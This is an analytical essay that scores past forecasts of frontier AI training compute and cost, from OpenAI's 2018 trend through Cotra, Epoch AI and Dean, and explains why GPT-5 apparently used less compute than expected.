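His conclusion held, because he presented these times as upper limits and the trend ended well before any of them. But the largest runs at that point cost around $10 million, far below either ceiling, so his calculation doesn't explain why the trend ended. Even Grok 4 cost only a fortieth of his limit for companies. At the slower 2.4-fold yearly growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues measured, the largest run would cost $500 million in 2025 and reach that $20 billion limit in late 2029.

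Lohn and Musser also calculated what the trend would cost at Google's cloud prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. A training run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If prices halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out at about the same time, since by December 2025 a single run would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

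CSET's 2022 report "AI and Compute" concluded that training compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months within two to three years, if it had not already done so, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop. Both predictions were right. The report was less accurate about what would come next. It expected AI progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to put talent ahead of computing power. But training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

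Lohn and Musser's forecast failed partly because of their view of parallel computing. They called traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips. One of the largest systems they described used 4,480 GPUs, whereas Meta has since run training on 98,000.

Lohn and Musser's estimates for particular models were much more accurate than their general outlook. They expected GPT-4 to need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's later estimate. They also described a much larger model that would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. At the same speed per chip, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly the size of Grok 4's training run. They thought a nation-state could afford it, but three years later xAI paid about a quarter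 as much to train Grok 4.

### Forecasts of spending

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report in 2020 on when developers would have enough compute to train an AI that transforms the economy. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the report's spending forecast assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years to reach about $100 billion in 2040. The $1 billion figure was consistent with OpenAI's 2018 trend and with the cash that large technology companies held. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely.

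Grok 4 cost about half of what Cotra predicted for 2025. Her implied figure for training compute was closer. Her 2020 model assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is within a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. Two errors cancelled out, because xAI spent half as much but got about 2.5 times as much computation for each dollar. In 2022 Cotra raised her assumption to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Combined with the original billion dollars, this gives a run nearly eight times too large.

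Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, also judges that Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close. It attributes her late date for transformative AI mainly to her underestimating progress in algorithms, a separate input that does not affect the FLOP count.

In the rest of Cotra's path, spending growth slows to a doubling every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year, much less than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues measured. Her path implies a run of about $1.4 billion in 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But the database can't include costs that nobody can estimate, so it is too early to judge this part of her forecast.

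The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that a run in 2023 had already cost more than that. Some teams noted that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and low forecasts generally came from multiplying current costs by a modest factor.

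One team supported its low forecast by citing Carey's argument that the trend was unsustainable. But Carey's limit for a privately funded training run was $20 billion, more than 500 times the superforecasters' median forecast. He had shown only that tenfold yearly growth must end, and slower growth could still continue for years.

A direct extrapolation of training costs did better. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* projected that the most expensive run in 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's estimated cost is close to the central value, about a third above it. It also falls within the interval, but that is a weak test because the interval spans a factor of 27.

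### Power and chips

In 2024, one forecaster gave a 33% chance that power limits would sharply slow growth in the number of chips per run after GPT-5. GPT-4 needed 15 to 25 megawatts, and the forecaster put the largest data centres at about 150 megawatts. GPT-5 might use ten times as many chips as GPT-4 and need 250 megawatts. Another tenfold increase would need 2.5 gigawatts, which might take four years to build.

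The construction time looks realistic, given that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2.7 gigawatts in 2028. But a tenfold increase over four years is growth of 1.8 times a year, slightly faster than the 1.69 times a year that Epoch AI measured for the largest runs since 2018. It is a slowdown only compared with the brief surge in investment after ChatGPT. The argument also relied on each run using a single site, although Google had already trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres. One outcome can't show whether 33% was the right probability, and OpenAI did not follow the assumed path for GPT-5 anyway.

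Forecasts of computing capacity have done well so far. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplied the hardware assumptions for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production, and forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the first forecast was about 10% too low. If the total keeps growing at the recent rate, it will reach about 52 million at the end of 2026, and the second forecast will be about 23% too low.

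He was also close on the leading developer, which he expected to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled to 1.74 million over that year, so its average was about 0.9 million if growth was steady.

Dean derived the size of the largest run from these figures. For the run from July 2025 to February 2026, he multiplied the world's stock by the leading company's share and by the part of that share used for training:

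18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

Dean estimated that this run would use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4, and that a run ending in May 2025 would already have used 10²⁷. No known run has reached either size. The stock was slightly larger than he expected, and OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was 10–15%, above his 9%, so if the forecast was wrong, the likely reason is that developers gave less of their compute to one run than he expected. OpenAI, for example, used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments. Dean called his section on usage a best guess and his section on chip production an informed forecast.

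Near-term forecasts for individual sites are easier still. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 now has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 50 runs a month at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. Lee also forecast over 225 runs a month at Fairwater Wisconsin by the end of 2027, but the site will probably reach that later because construction is behind schedule.

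### Why GPT-5 was smaller than expected

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, so many people expected the same for GPT-5. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would have been 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer puts the expected figure at 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone. GPT-5 instead probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI infers this and considers it very likely, but OpenAI has not published either model's training compute.

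The expectation was well above the general trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. At the trend rate of 4.2 to 5 times a year, training compute would have grown about 30 to 50 times in that period. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a 100-fold increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.

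OpenAI also lacked the chips. According to SemiAnalysis, it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so 100 times the compute in the same time would take

25,000 × 100 ÷ 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s

By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Even a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

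GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt by OpenAI at GPT-5. Josh You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Reinforcement learning let developers improve models with less additional compute. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, while requiring far less additional compute. The new methods also let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

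| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These are Epoch AI's illustrative figures, and the size of the saving depends on which benchmark analysts use.

The saving explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A larger model takes longer to make the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Developers also need many trial runs to find out what works, and a large supply of suitable tasks. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although OpenAI could have made one by distilling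 a larger model.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used a larger model to generate GPT-5's training data, counting that model's compute could make GPT-5's total larger than GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the growth in training compute. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would match it in eight months, and tripling it after that would make the total much larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that a shortage of good training text or reinforcement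 learning tasks could prevent this.

It is unknown whether later models returned to the trend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute. Grok 4, one of the largest known runs, came out the same summer as GPT-5 and was on the trend, with about 25 times GPT-4's training compute. But most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

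### The scores

| Forecast | What it extended | Limit assumed | Implied value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, carried forward | Growth of the largest runs, 2012–2017 | None for several years | 5 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in July 2025 | At least 1,000 times too high |
| Carey, 2018 | The same trend | $20 billion for companies, $200 billion for government | Trend over by about 2024, or 2028 with much cheaper chips | Held, but the trend ended long before the limits |
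| Cotra, 2020 | Spending on the largest run | Company cash, later 1% of GDP | $1 billion and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | Cost twice too high, compute close |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | OpenAI's trend | Cost, chip supply, parallel computing | Trend broken by 2025 | Held, but later growth was faster than they expected |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Recent training costs | Unsustainable spending | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Too low by 2023 |
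| Epoch AI's cost projection | Growth in training costs | – | $380 million in 2025 | Close |
| Power forecast, 2024 | Chips and power per run | Time to build a 2.5-gigawatt site | 33% chance of slower growth after GPT-5 | Cannot be scored |
| 100-fold step to GPT-5 | Increase per GPT generation | None | 1–2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Much too high |
| Dean, 2025: world stock | Chip output and efficiency | Packaging and memory | 18 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 40 million in 2026 | About 10% and 23% too low |
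| Dean, 2025: largest run | Stock and the leader's share of it | The same | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 | Eight times the largest known run, unconfirmed |
| Lee, 2025 | Sites under construction | – | Over 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026 | Held |

### Sources of error

The largest miss came from treating a short, unusual period as the long-term trend. OpenAI's data covered a little over five years, in which developers moved from a few graphics cards to hundreds or more. Extending that growth almost eight years into the future greatly magnified any error in the slope. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, uncertainty about the slope contributes more than all future shocks combined when a forecast extends that far relative to its data. The superforecasters made the opposite mistake by extrapolating from the years that followed, when costs stayed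 near $10 million. A longer record covering both periods would have given a growth rate between the two.

Treating a limit as fixed caused smaller errors, but they affected the advice people drew from the forecasts. Lohn and Musser underestimated how many chips engineers could spread a run over. The *Asterisk* essay on memory made a similar mistake when it assumed that one chip's bandwidth limits a whole run. Carey's and Lohn and Musser's main conclusions still held because the trend they were testing was so steep. A tenfold error in a ceiling changes the date when compute reaches it by less than a year if compute grows more than tenfold a year, but by 1.6 years if it grows 4.2 times a year. Anyone predicting the end of today's slower trend therefore needs better estimates of the limits than the sceptics of 2018 and 2022 did.

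Other gains happen only once, but forecasters can easily mistake them for part of a steady trend. The early move to many chips in parallel was one. The saving from reasoning methods may be another, which would weaken the claim, common in 2025, that developers no longer needed larger runs. A developer can cut pre-training compute tenfold by adding a small amount of reinforcement learning, but can't repeat the saving once reinforcement learning itself uses a lot of compute. Longer training runs are the clearest current example, since Epoch AI expects them to stop adding to compute growth around 2027.

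Forecasts can also fail because developers choose to use less compute than their capacity allows. OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though it had already shown it could do the larger one. Dean's forecast may have failed in the same way. Epoch AI's 2024 report avoided this problem by estimating only what would be feasible in 2030. A small run in 2030 would not prove that estimate wrong, but the estimate is little help in predicting what developers will do.

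### Forecasts that secrecy may leave unscored

Several recent forecasts concern training runs that developers may never describe publicly. You's forecast was that no pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least that much compute before June 2027. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but it can count only models whose compute it can estimate.

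Secrecy also makes forecasts of continued growth easier to confirm than forecasts of a slowdown. One credible disclosure of a 10²⁷ FLOP run would settle RAND's question and refute You's forecast if the run took place before 2027, but the absence of a disclosure can't show that nobody made such a run. Analysts can still use satellite images and chip sales to work out how large a run the hardware could have supported.
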